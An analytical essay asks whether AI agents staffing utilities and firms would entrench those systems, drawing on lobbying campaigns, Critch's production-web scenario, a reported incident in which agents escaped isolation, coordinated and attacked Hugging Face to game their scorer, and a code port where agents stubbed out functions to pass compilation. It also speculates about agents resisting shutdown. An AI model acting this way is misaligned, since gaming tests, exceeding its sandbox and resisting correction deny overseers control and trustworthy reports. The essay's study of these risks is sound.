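Access to officials depends more on people. A lobbyist may get a meeting because an official has found her reliable before, or because she represents someone the official cannot risk offending. Southern California Gas and its allies also asked mayors to write letters, testify and pass resolutions against the clean-air rules. An AI could have drafted all the text, but the mayors had to agree to put their names to it, and their objections mattered because voters had elected them.

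| Work | How far AI does it | What still depends on people or companies |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring bills | Can do most of it | The client decides what matters to it |
| Drafting text | Can do most of it | Someone with authority approves it, and an official has to adopt it |
| Mobilising supporters | Assists with targeting and personalised letters | Real supporters have to agree, and a client pays |
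| Persuading | Beat experts in text conversations with strangers | Officials can refuse to engage |
| Gaining access | Can write and send requests | Officials choose whom to meet, often on the basis of past dealings |
| Promises and threats | Can draft and deliver them | A person, company or public body must be able to carry them out |

### Rules for comments by AI

A California law now limits one way AI can take part directly in politics. Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced the bill, SB 1159, soon after the South Coast campaign came to light. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* records final votes of 74 to 0 in the Assembly and 37 to 0 in the Senate. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159*.

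The law bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency. It also frees agencies from having to treat messages from AI as if they came from people. California guarantees members of the public a chance to speak at meetings and a response within ten days to requests for records, and Cabaldon did not want agencies to owe the same to software. According to an April analysis of the bill, the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1159* (2026), words such as "person" and "member of the public" would exclude AI systems and autonomous agents.

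People may still use a chatbot to improve a letter, provided they don't send far more than an ordinary person would. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) notes that AI has made it easier for individuals to take part. CiviClick supports the law and claims its platform already complies. Its support is unsurprising, since consultants can still use AI to write to officials on behalf of people who have agreed to it.

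California already had a narrower law, the Bot Act of 2019, which requires automated online accounts to disclose that they are bots if they try to influence people about politics or commerce. SB 1159 may leave a gap on paid lobbying. In March, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159* (2026) analysed a version of the bill that also covered the Political Reform Act of 1974, which regulates lobbyists, among others. The final law's list of amended sections includes none from that act, so the law appears not to settle whether an AI system could itself be a lobbyist.

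These rules keep a human in the process, but perhaps only one. If an agent has no right to address a board, a company needs a person to speak for it, and that person could refuse. But the company could then look for another speaker, who is much easier to replace than a crew of line repairers.

Agencies could also use AI to handle the volume of comments. The Society of Environmental Journalists' notice *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that the US government is experimenting with AI in rulemaking. Former federal officials warn that courts could overturn the resulting decisions. The warning concerns rulemaking in general, so it doesn't show that agencies let AI read public comments. An AI could summarise 20,000 letters in an afternoon, but the summary would be misleading if the letters were forged. As a simpler remedy, the San Francisco district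 has suggested replacing its email address with a website where it can check who is commenting.

### Who chose to defend the system

No AI agent decided to defend a system in any of these cases. Broadband for America commissioned the net neutrality campaign, Klink hired CiviClick, the Bay Area Council paid for its letters, and researchers told the models in the experiments what to argue. An agent may have campaigned on its own initiative elsewhere. Reporters and prosecutors traced these campaigns by looking for forged names and paying clients, and a campaign by an agent acting alone might involve neither.

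The evidence therefore supports premise 2 for monitoring, drafting and text-based persuasion, but not for a lobbyist's whole role. In the invented utility's table, agents did all 200 weekly jobs in regulation and lobbying. They could plausibly do most of these, but the company would still need someone with authority to make promises on its behalf.

The campaigns are not evidence for premise 3, that agents take on the commitment to preserve a system when they take on the work. Klink's client wanted gas heaters to stay on sale, but there is no sign that the software did, and a supporter of heat pumps could have hired a similar platform to argue the opposite.

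## Whose interests an AI-run system would serve

Hughes's account of momentum relies on vested interests, such as those of an engineer who has spent twenty years on large steam turbines and has a career to lose if her utility abandons them. An AI agent that takes over her job has no salary or pension, and the same model could work for a solar company the next day. So premise 3, that agents who take over the work also take on the commitment to preserve the system, needs another explanation of why an agent would preserve anything.

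Some vested interests would remain after the engineer left. The owners and lenders would still have capital in the utility. The company that supplies the AI model would also acquire a vested interest, because the utility would pay it every month, but the supplier would earn just as much if the agents ran wind farms.

### Four reasons an agent might preserve a system

Suppose agents run all of the invented utility, and its owners decide to close it and hand its customers to a rival. The outcome depends on why the agents had kept it going.

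The agents may have done so only because the owners told them to, in which case they will stop when the owners say so. Such agents have only operational autonomy. The utility could still seem immovable to a customer or a mayor, because the agents never tire of carrying out the owners' wishes. But the vested interest belongs to the owners, and Hughes's denial of autonomy applies to this utility as much as it did to Chicago's.

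Training might also dispose agents to keep the utility running when nobody there has asked them to. A developer that rewards a model for finishing tasks may produce one that tries to get round every obstacle, including an order to wind up the business. If nobody endorses that behaviour, it counts as self-direction. It could also free the utility from its owners' control until the developer retrained the model or the owners managed to replace it.

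Competition can preserve a system even if its agents have no disposition to preserve it. If firms that slow down lose their customers to firms that don't, most of the firms left after some years will be ones that kept going, whatever their agents were instructed to do. That would give the industry some independence from human control, because an owner who changed course alone would go out of business. The industry would not need to be self-directed for this to happen, and a government could still change the conditions for every firm at once.

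Competition does not reliably preserve any particular system, though. A local electricity network usually has a monopoly, so no rival can drive it out of business for changing course. Where rivals exist, they may ruin the established system, as the owners of small power plants began to do to the American utilities after 1978. Competition favours whatever is cheap or grows fast, which may not be the established system.

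Lastly, an agent might have acquired goals of its own and need the utility to achieve them, perhaps because it powers the agent's computers. The agent would then have something to lose if the utility closed, as the engineer did. This would be self-direction in the fullest sense. If the agents could also resist retraining and shutdown, the utility would be independent of human control too.

These cases look the same in normal operation, because all of them produce a working utility. The owners could learn more by ordering the utility to close. If the agents comply at once, they were probably following instructions. If they stall, the owners could put the same model in charge of another business and order that closed too. A model that stalls there as well probably has a general disposition from training, whereas one that stalls only at the utility may have a goal that the utility serves.

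### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch, who works on the risks of advanced AI, uses several versions of one story to describe how competition could move a whole economy away from human interests without anyone intending it.

In the first version, technology companies sell software that recommends profitable decisions to managers. The managers find that the software can also direct their staff, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Mostly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another because they close deals faster than companies run by people. They join with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything to form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years, most of them have replaced all their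 human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

Each company is, loosely speaking, trying to maximise production in its own industry. Its actual objective is a large set of numerical parameters that nobody can interpret, which developers tuned early in the software's development to get good business results. Goods become very cheap, which makes it hard to bring a legal case against the companies, since competition law judges them largely by whether consumers benefit. The companies also stop using banks, so regulators lose the records they would need for an audit.

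Board members eventually cannot tell whether their companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, people rely on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut down their well-defended facilities. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and the machines do not, gradually run out.

Critch then changes the details of the story, but the ending stays the same. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, the banks automate too and governments demand fuller reports, until countries with strict rules relax them to keep up with countries that have lax ones. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach its result whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and that person catches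 up, and it hardly matters who walks in front.

According to Critch, a control loop of some kind probably keeps such a process going. In the production web, the loop is competitive pressure, which rewards fast producers and eliminates slow ones, including people. This resembles Ellul's self-augmenting technique, with software in place of his enthusiastic technicians. But Critch thinks people can act on the loop by reducing the pressure or giving companies more cooperative ways to deal with one another. He doubts fixing or closing one company at a time would be enough.

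### Christiano's objection

In the comments under the post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked why the shareholders do so badly. Suppose a firm's AI systems are aligned with its shareholders, meaning that they do what the shareholders want. Such a firm would also automate, trade at high speed and reinvest most of its earnings, but it would pay its owners when they asked for their money. Christiano argued that competition explains why firms produce a great deal, but not what the owners do with the proceeds. If drinking water ran short, an aligned firm would work as hard to secure water as it had to build factories. An aligned AI chief executive would also warn the board if it saw disaster coming.

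One could reply that owners who spend money on human needs will lose out to owners who reinvest everything. Christiano thought this effect was too slow to matter. He imagined an economy whose average saver puts away 99 per cent while he puts away only 95. By the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, he estimated, his share of the world's wealth would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of income saved, his share shrinks by the factor

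10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69,

so he would lose nearer a third. Either way he would be thousands of times richer than when he started. Taxes, he added, already move far more than that from high savers to low savers.

Critch replied by describing how a fairly well-aligned company could drift from its board's wishes. At first the AI chief executive meets the board regularly, and the board corrects the AI's course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to go ahead without them. The AI may even warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well. The boards of competing companies would all prefer that everyone kept up the meetings, but they fail to reach an agreement, and competition law may discourage them from trying.

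He also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. If each of a million decisions preserved 99.99 per cent of the existing alignment, almost none would remain, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is less than 10^−43. The calculation is only an illustration, and it assumes that all the small errors go in the same direction and that nobody corrects any of them. The cancelled meetings are therefore the important part of the story, because they are the feedback loop that Hughes thought people had to complete.

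Christiano answered that a central example of misalignment is a system that keeps its owners satisfied from day to day while drifting away from what they want. So he and Critch disagreed partly about what "aligned" means. Critch called the AI chief executive aligned because it followed the board's instruction to speed up, while Christiano called it misaligned because of the eventual outcome.

They also disagreed about facts. Christiano has to assume that developers can make AI systems reliable enough to act for months without supervision and still hand back control when asked. Critch's argument requires that a firm gains an advantage by dropping the meetings, and that neither boards nor governments will stop the race. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, doubted that governments would fail. He argued that a handful of powerful states could force a slowdown, and that honest AI advisers would warn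 their leaders in time. In 2021 Critch estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that such a race between cultures would cause human extinction this century.

Even if Christiano is right, the firms he describes serve their shareholders. Somebody who owns no shares in an AI-run utility could find it as hard to influence as Critch's production web, and would depend on taxes and regulation for any say in it. Shareholders' interests are not fully protected either, because, as another commenter pointed out, firms generally aim to raise the value of their shares, which is different from benefiting shareholders. A shareholder who lives downwind of the utility's power station might prefer cleaner air to a higher share price.

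### Goals that no member holds

Christiano also asked how the web could pursue maximum production if none of its agents cared about production for its own sake. Philosophers have studied a smaller version of this question, whether an organisation can hold a goal that none of its members holds. Christian List and Philip Pettit, who developed a theory of group agency, think it can.

*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) gives List's definition of an intentional agent as an entity with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both. The definition doesn't mention a brain, so a utility company might meet it if its forecasts served as the first kind of state, its investment plan served as the second, and its staff carried out the plan.

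A vote shows how the organisation's goal can differ from its members' goals. A utility's three directors might agree to build a large power station only if demand will grow, a large station is the cheapest way to meet that demand, and the regulator will let them recover the cost.

| | Will demand grow? | Is a large station cheapest? | Will the regulator allow it? | Should we build? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
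| First director | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second director | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third director | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every director opposes the station, each for a different reason. But if the board votes on the reasons and then applies its rule, it has to build the station. Voting directly on the station would mean rejecting a plan that the board's recorded judgments support. List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure meeting a few modest conditions can rule out such contradictions in every case. To keep its positions consistent, a board must sometimes adopt one that its majority rejects, or even, as here, one that nobody favours.

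The same could happen with AI agents in the three seats. Copies of one model with the same information would probably vote alike, but a utility might well give its planning, purchasing and regulatory agents different data and instructions. Each would do its job properly, yet the company would build a station that none of them recommended. This is only a mild form of self-direction, because whoever set up the procedure can overrule the result, but it becomes more serious if nobody checks what the agents decided.

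The same typology includes the sceptical view that a group has intentions only "as if", either by analogy with a person or because a legal system treats it that way. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) suggests deciding whether a system is an agent by asking whether treating it as one explains its behaviour well, a test he adapts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. To have free will, in his account, the system must also have alternatives to choose from, and its own goals and beliefs must make the difference to what it does. List applies the same conditions to people and machines, but leaves open whether any current AI system meets them.

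If we can predict what an AI-run utility will do from its owners' written instructions, the simplest explanation is that the goal is the owners'. The case that the utility has a goal of its own would be stronger if it kept building large stations after its owners had changed their minds and replaced every agent with a different model. The goal would then seem to lie in the company's procedures and records.

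In *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, Kuipers (2012) used a definition from a leading AI textbook to call ordinary corporations intelligent agents. He thought the danger of robots taking over was very small, and wanted readers to notice the artificial agents they already lived among.

Critch declined to call the production web an agent, because he thought the label would cause more confusion than it was worth. He was probably right, since competing firms have no procedure like a board's for turning separate judgments into a decision. Group agency can explain how one AI-run company might hold a goal that none of its agents holds, but not how a market could. Critch's story doesn't require the market to have a goal, because firms that produce more will outgrow the others even if nobody wants maximum production.

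### Companies without human members

An AI-run utility could also have no shareholders, and Christiano's argument depends on them. Since 2014 the American legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that existing law may permit a company with no human members. Somebody founds a limited liability company, whose owners, called members, can write most of its rules. The founder writes rules that require the company to do whatever a certain algorithm decides and to continue if its last member leaves. The founder then leaves. The company can own property and make contracts, so in effect the algorithm can too, even though no statute recognises it as a person.

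Critics object that the model law many American states follow dissolves a company after 90 days without a member. Defenders of the argument suggest that two companies could own each other, so that neither would ever be without a member. Critics also doubt that a court would accept such an arrangement, because the legislators who wrote these laws had people in mind.

Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepted Bayern's reasoning in 2018 but warned about the results. He expected "algorithmic entities" to do best at first in crime, where having no human controller helps most. He argued that governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. A company that dislikes one state's rules can move its registration to another, and states compete for registrations. The countries Critch describes relax their rules on AI-run firms for much the same reason.

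Neither argument requires AI itself to become a legal person, though some people propose that as well. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) compares their case with theories of the corporation, including the realist theory, which holds that a corporation develops its own interests and identity. But people can trace a corporation's decisions to its shareholders and human agents, whereas even the makers of an AI system may not understand what it does. Developers could build autonomy into a system and then disclaim responsibility for it. The paper also points out that AI can take part in commerce without becoming a legal person.

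Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting legal personhood to AI, and California's SB 1159 excludes AI systems from the "persons" to whom public agencies owe a hearing. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by preventing AI systems from owning property or managing a company. The difference matters for Bayern's scheme because, under a law that only denies personhood to AI, the company would still be a legal person and the algorithm would merely be its way of making decisions.

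A memberless company seems more likely in online trade than in electricity supply, where a regulator can refuse a licence to an applicant that won't name its owners. If one did run a utility, it would resemble a charitable trust bound by a dead founder's terms, but with no trustees to ask a court to change them.

### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

This leaves open whether AI agents pursue goals that nobody gave them. The best-documented case is an incident in July 2026. OpenAI invited two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at the company.

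In a test, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents separate cybersecurity tasks. It meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their tasks.

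Many of these agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter post with the same title, confirms that this was the most common motive in the agents' reasoning, and adds that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The agents therefore chose the attack themselves, but they used it to pursue a goal they had been assigned.

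Some of their conduct is harder to explain that way. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, and Wijk and colleagues report a general inclination to help "peers". One agent took over the work of an earlier one and handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, was struck by how the agents focused on collective efforts over individual goals. The agents had at least the beginnings of an organisation, with a division of labour and a shared project. But the project would have helped most of them pass their own tests, so the group's goal was close to its members' own goals.

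Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* concludes that the agents had no ends of their own, because they broke out of their confinement only to serve an assigned goal. Its test of real agency is whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. A minority of the agents refused to join the attack and called it unethical. The article attributes this to chance, since the same models refused in some runs and joined in others. That suspicion is reasonable, but researchers could test it better by giving one model the same order many times and checking whether it refuses consistently and for the same reason.

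The behaviour most likely came from training. In its technical report, quoted by Reece (2026), OpenAI says the agents rarely "gave up" even when a task seemed impossible, and that some tried riskier strategies as they put in more effort. According to Social Europe, the agents had behaved similarly during training. OpenAI wiped their channels of communication before the test, but the agents rebuilt them because training had reinforced the habit. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose, so their report doesn't confirm this explanation.

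They also had to leave much of the reading to AI, including one of the models involved in the attack, because no person could have read all the transcripts in the time available. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and that it now wants independent researchers to investigate the "motives" behind the worst of them.

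### From a task to a stake

An agent that wants a passing mark loses nothing if the testing system closes the day after it gets one. The turbine engineer would lose something if her utility closed, even in ten years, so she has a reason to oppose plans that don't affect her current work. The agents at OpenAI showed no comparable concern for the system they worked in. They tried to tamper with the scoring of their test, and some volunteered for experiments that would probably end their own part in it.

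The agents' project also faded quickly. Activity against Hugging Face dropped on 12 July, after many runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified. The attack had produced little of use to the agents. They stopped pursuing the goal when their runs ended, without anyone having persuaded them to give it up.

The messages and the model's disposition to persist did outlast the individual runs. Newcomers could still read the messages, and agents that arrived during the attack joined it very quickly. A utility outlasts its engineers in a similar way, through its records and training practices.

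Running a utility has no natural end either. Suppose an agent is instructed to keep the power on for thirty years, passes its notes to each successor, and runs on a model that rarely abandons a task. It might resist the utility's closure as stubbornly as the engineer would, even though it has no career to protect. That resistance would come from its instructions and training together, so Premise 3 could be true in practice even though no agent had a vested interest in Hughes's sense.

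Whether this is true depends on what an agent does when the person who gave it instructions withdraws them. The July incident shows agents breaking rules to finish a task, which is a bad sign, but it doesn't show how they would respond if someone with the authority to do so cancelled the task. If they would stop, the commitment to the utility still lies with whoever can give that order, but if they would treat the order as another obstacle, the commitment has passed to the agents.

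## Whether AI staff make a system easier or harder to redirect

If AI agents give up a task when someone with the authority to cancel it does so, a system they run could have less momentum than the ones Hughes studied, because redirecting them would take only new instructions. A utility that wanted to stop building large stations had to retrain its engineers or wait for them to retire, and the engineers could argue against the plan in the meantime.

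This objection is serious because it accepts premise 1, that people carry a system's momentum. If momentum consists of people's careers, habits and skills, much of it should disappear when those people leave.

### The cost of a change and the authority to order it

How easily a system changes course depends on the resources the change requires and on who can order it. AI staff could reduce the resources needed without affecting who has the authority.

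Suppose the invented utility wants to replace its large power stations with many small ones. In this made-up example, the new plant costs $2 billion, and retraining or replacing the human staff costs another $100 million. If agents do the work and new instructions cost nothing, the utility saves the $100 million, which is less than 5 per cent of the total. Using agents makes a bigger difference than that if opposition from the staff had blocked the plan. But if the lenders had blocked it, they can still do so.

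Solar and wind power became much cheaper in South Africa, but Eskom, the state-owned monopoly that controls almost all of the country's electricity system, could still hold up their adoption. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, 2018) describes how a programme that began in 2011 procured more than 5,000 megawatts from 77 independent projects, while bid prices for solar and wind fell by more than half in three years. The projects needed contracts to sell their power, however, and Eskom delayed signing them. AI staff could have drafted those contracts in minutes, or reasons for delay just as quickly, depending on what Eskom's managers asked for.

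### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

Companies get stuck with old software for much the same reasons that utilities get stuck with old equipment. Rewriting a large program in another programming language can take a team years, and customers see no benefit until the end. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that AI agents took 11 days to do this for Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code and has over 22 million downloads a month.

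Jarred Sumner wrote the first version of Bun in the programming language Zig. Zig programmers have to release memory themselves when the program has finished with it, and Bun kept leaking memory or crashing because somebody had missed a case. Rust can release memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program runs. But Sumner estimates that translating Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, with no time for other improvements, and says the team would never have done it.

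The agents did the work between 3 and 14 May 2026, and Sumner published his account in July. He had good reason to present the project favourably, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and the agents ran on a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices.

Sumner was the only engineer supervising. He spent three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust, had agents write the rules down, and tried the rules on three of the 1,448 files. He then ran about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 agents working at once. Typically one agent wrote a piece of code and two others looked for faults in it without seeing the first agent's reasoning. When the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, the agents worked through them in batches. Finally they ran Bun's existing tests, which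 make more than a million checks. The tests are written in TypeScript, so they worked on the Rust version just as they had on the Zig one.

Two episodes support the objection. Early on, agents kept disrupting one another's unfinished work, and later they made code compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones. Sumner changed the instructions both times, and the second problem stopped within hours. Sixty-four engineers would probably have taken longer to change a bad habit. But someone still had to recognise that an empty function was not what the instruction meant.

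Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, doubts that the tests were good enough. *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026) points out that they missed many bugs in the Zig version, so passing them is weak evidence about a million new lines that he regards as unreviewed. Sumner says he read a lot of the code himself, and AI reviewers checked the rest. Kelley has his own interest in the dispute, but the results partly support him. Every test passed before Sumner merged the new code, yet he lists 19 faults that the translation introduced. In one, an agent left in a temporary value that cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects hit the limit. The team has fixed all 19, and Sumner counts 128 older bugs that the new version fixes.

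Others outside the company were more impressed. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026), a developer's blog post, calls the decision understandable and well executed, and credits the careful procedure. Willison (2026) searched the copy of Claude Code on his own computer and found the names of 563 Rust source files. This confirms that Anthropic ships the new Bun to customers, but not that the new version works better.

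Willison (2026) also quotes the developer Mitchell Hashimoto, who concluded that programming languages increasingly no longer lock projects in, and that Bun could now move to almost any language in a week or two. If so, one kind of change has become far easier. But Sumner deliberately changed as little as possible. He kept Bun's architecture and features, and made the Rust resemble the Zig so that his team could still maintain it. In Hughes's terms, the agents replaced part of the system's mass but did not change its direction. Sumner also did not have to persuade a lender or a regulator before he merged the code.

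### Why code is easier to replace than plant

A company can run new software beside the old version, compare the results and discard the new one if it fails. But few programs are as easy to replace as Bun. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely thinks others could repeat the process if they have a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, have an extremely robust set of tests, and are willing to spend heavily on AI without knowing how well it will work.

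A bank, a tax office or a utility may have none of these. Suppose a utility's billing program is forty years old and its programmers have retired. Agents could record what the program does and write tests from that, but the tests would preserve its errors too. If the program charges 300 farms an unusually low rate, someone has to find out whether that is a bug or a promise the company made in 1986. In the productivity study by He and colleagues, AI also raised output much less in older code than in new, which is another reason for caution.

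Physical plant takes even longer to replace. Agents could redesign a power station overnight, but builders would need years to build it, and the owner would still owe money on the old one. Sovacool and colleagues trace the decline of Britain's coal system from the 1930s to the 2010s. Smog, clean-air laws, cheap oil, a hostile government and a switch to gas all worked against the system, but it still produced 44 million tons of coal in 1995 and 9 million in 2015.

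Changing contracts and laws requires other people's consent. A utility that has promised to buy coal for twenty years can leave the contract only with the supplier's agreement or by paying compensation, and legislators must vote to change a law. Agents can draft the changes faster, but drafting rarely accounts for most of the delay.

### Skills that people lose

Sumner could direct 64 agents partly because he had once written Bun by hand. His successors may not have the knowledge he gained from that if agents do the work from the start. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, identified the same problem in chemical plants and aircraft cockpits.

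Bainbridge observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machinery and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have lost hers by the time she has to take over, when something is wrong and the job is harder than usual. She can't learn the job well in a classroom either, because people come to understand a process by controlling it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

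Even a highly motivated person loses concentration after about half an hour of monitoring a screen on which little happens. And if a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

A utility's directors would be in the same position if they wanted a different kind of grid. They would still have the formal authority to order the agents to build it. But without engineers of their own, they would find that authority hard to use, because they would depend on the agents to tell them what the grid would cost, which alternatives existed and whether the work was going as they had asked.

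Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She also knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual, which may have helped the company by keeping them in practice. Strauch's later review, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, describes the problems Bainbridge raised as "still unresolved after all these years".

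Recent evidence on the loss of skill comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it to point out suspicious growths. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

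According to The Hospitalist, once the centres had the AI, they randomly assigned procedures to be done with or without it, so doctors weren't choosing which patients to examine unaided. But the comparison over time was not randomised, and the mix of patients or the season may explain some of the fall.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres rather than adenomas, so the Norwegian rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

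| Doctors | What they found | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | At least one adenoma | 28.4% | Not part of the comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Norway, the only statistically significant change was the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI. A modest loss of skill is still possible, because experienced doctors' estimated odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times their earlier odds, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.76 to 1.12. Some of the inexperienced doctors also performed very few procedures in the last phase.

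So it is uncertain whether working with AI for some months erodes skill. But these doctors still handled the instrument themselves. If agents take over a planner's whole job, the planner gets no practice, and the person who later supervises those agents may never have done the job. That is closer to Bainbridge's worry, and neither study tested it.

### Dependence on a model supplier

When Gergely met Sumner in San Francisco in the summer of 2026, US export controls had made Fable unavailable. The port was already finished, and the model later became available again. The same interruption would have left a utility whose control room ran on that model alone without any staff there, on the orders of a government that might not be its own.

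A utility that depends on a supplier's AI model is easier to stop, but not easier for its owners to redirect. The owners can only give instructions that the model will follow. The supplier may also withdraw a version they rely on, or release a new one that responds differently to the same instructions. Either could change all of the utility's AI staff on the same day, which an employer of human engineers would never have had to accept.

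This dependence could be fairly easy to end, though. If the utility keeps its records and procedures in plain language, a rival's model may be able to use them, and agents could do much of the work of moving, as they did for Bun. A cautious owner would always have two suppliers' models doing some of the work, to test whether they are interchangeable. But if only a few companies make models good enough for the job, one government may have power over all of them.

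### When a model learns from its users

Owners with full control of their agents might also stop wanting change, because the agents keep confirming what the owners already believe. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this could trap whole populations in false beliefs. A model learns from what people write, and people then treat its answers as independent confirmation, so both count the same evidence twice.

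In their mathematical version, one AI and *N* − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number. For a utility, it could be the demand for electricity in ten years. All of them keep taking slightly inaccurate measurements, and the users also take account of the AI's estimate, while the AI takes account of theirs. Let *λ*₁ be the AI's trust in each user and *λ*₂ each user's trust in the AI, where 1 means as much trust as in one's own belief. The group becomes certain of a wrong answer if

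(*N* − 1) *λ*₁ *λ*₂ > 1.

The left side is the factor by which confidence grows each time it passes from the users to the AI and back. If the factor is above 1, this recycled confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add evidence only at a steady rate. Early errors therefore outweigh the new evidence, however long everyone keeps measuring. With 100 users, the factor exceeds 1 if both levels of trust are even slightly above 0.1, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

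Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model played members of the public. Another copy played an expert who had formed its view from theirs without their knowledge. On all four topics tested, the group's opinions moved towards one extreme and became much less varied. But the copies had been told how far to trust the expert, so the simulations show that the mechanism can work, not that people behave this way.

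The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's GPT models, and measured the variety of users' ideas about morality, politics and religion. It fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes with enough data, as expected if newer versions had learned from users. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. The researchers don't know why the drops occurred, and they call the evidence preliminary.

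A narrower range of ideas is also very different from a false belief that nobody can correct. Still, a utility could easily build such a loop by accident. If its planners copy the model's demand forecasts into their reports, and the supplier or the utility trains the next model on those reports, the new model will repeat the old forecasts and seem to confirm them. The planners could avoid this by marking which figures came from a model. They could also compare old forecasts with metered demand and trust the model less when it was wrong, which might bring the factor back below 1.

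### One owner or many principals

Suppose a city owns the utility and its council can reinstruct every agent at once. If the council votes for small power stations, the agents can stop ordering parts for large ones the next day. The city still has to pay for the new plant, but nobody inside the company delays the change. The objection is right about this utility, provided the agents obey. But a foolish order, or one from an intruder with the council's password, would take effect just as fast.

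Now suppose that the utility, its lenders, the turbine manufacturer and the large customers all use agents from different suppliers. Each organisation's agents act on its behalf, and no other organisation can reinstruct them. If the utility's agents start planning small stations, the lenders' agents will still protect the loans on the large ones, and the manufacturer's will hold the utility to its turbine orders. This system is much like the one Hughes described, except that its staff work faster.

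If ten such organisations must all agree to a change, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten agree is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. Agents could improve those odds by making it easier to work out how the winners might compensate the losers. They could also make matters worse by making contracts so easy to write that the organisations sign many more, because somebody must later agree to undo each one.

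When a system has many principals, a change can begin without an order, as it did in American electricity supply after 1978. AI agents acting for the financiers who backed the utilities' new competitors might have noticed the opportunity sooner and would have had no old colleagues to disappoint. South Africa's independent producers had a harder time because they needed contracts from Eskom, which stood to lose by signing them. A system with many principals is therefore easier to redirect if newcomers can bypass the organisations that benefit from the old course, and harder if they need those organisations' consent.

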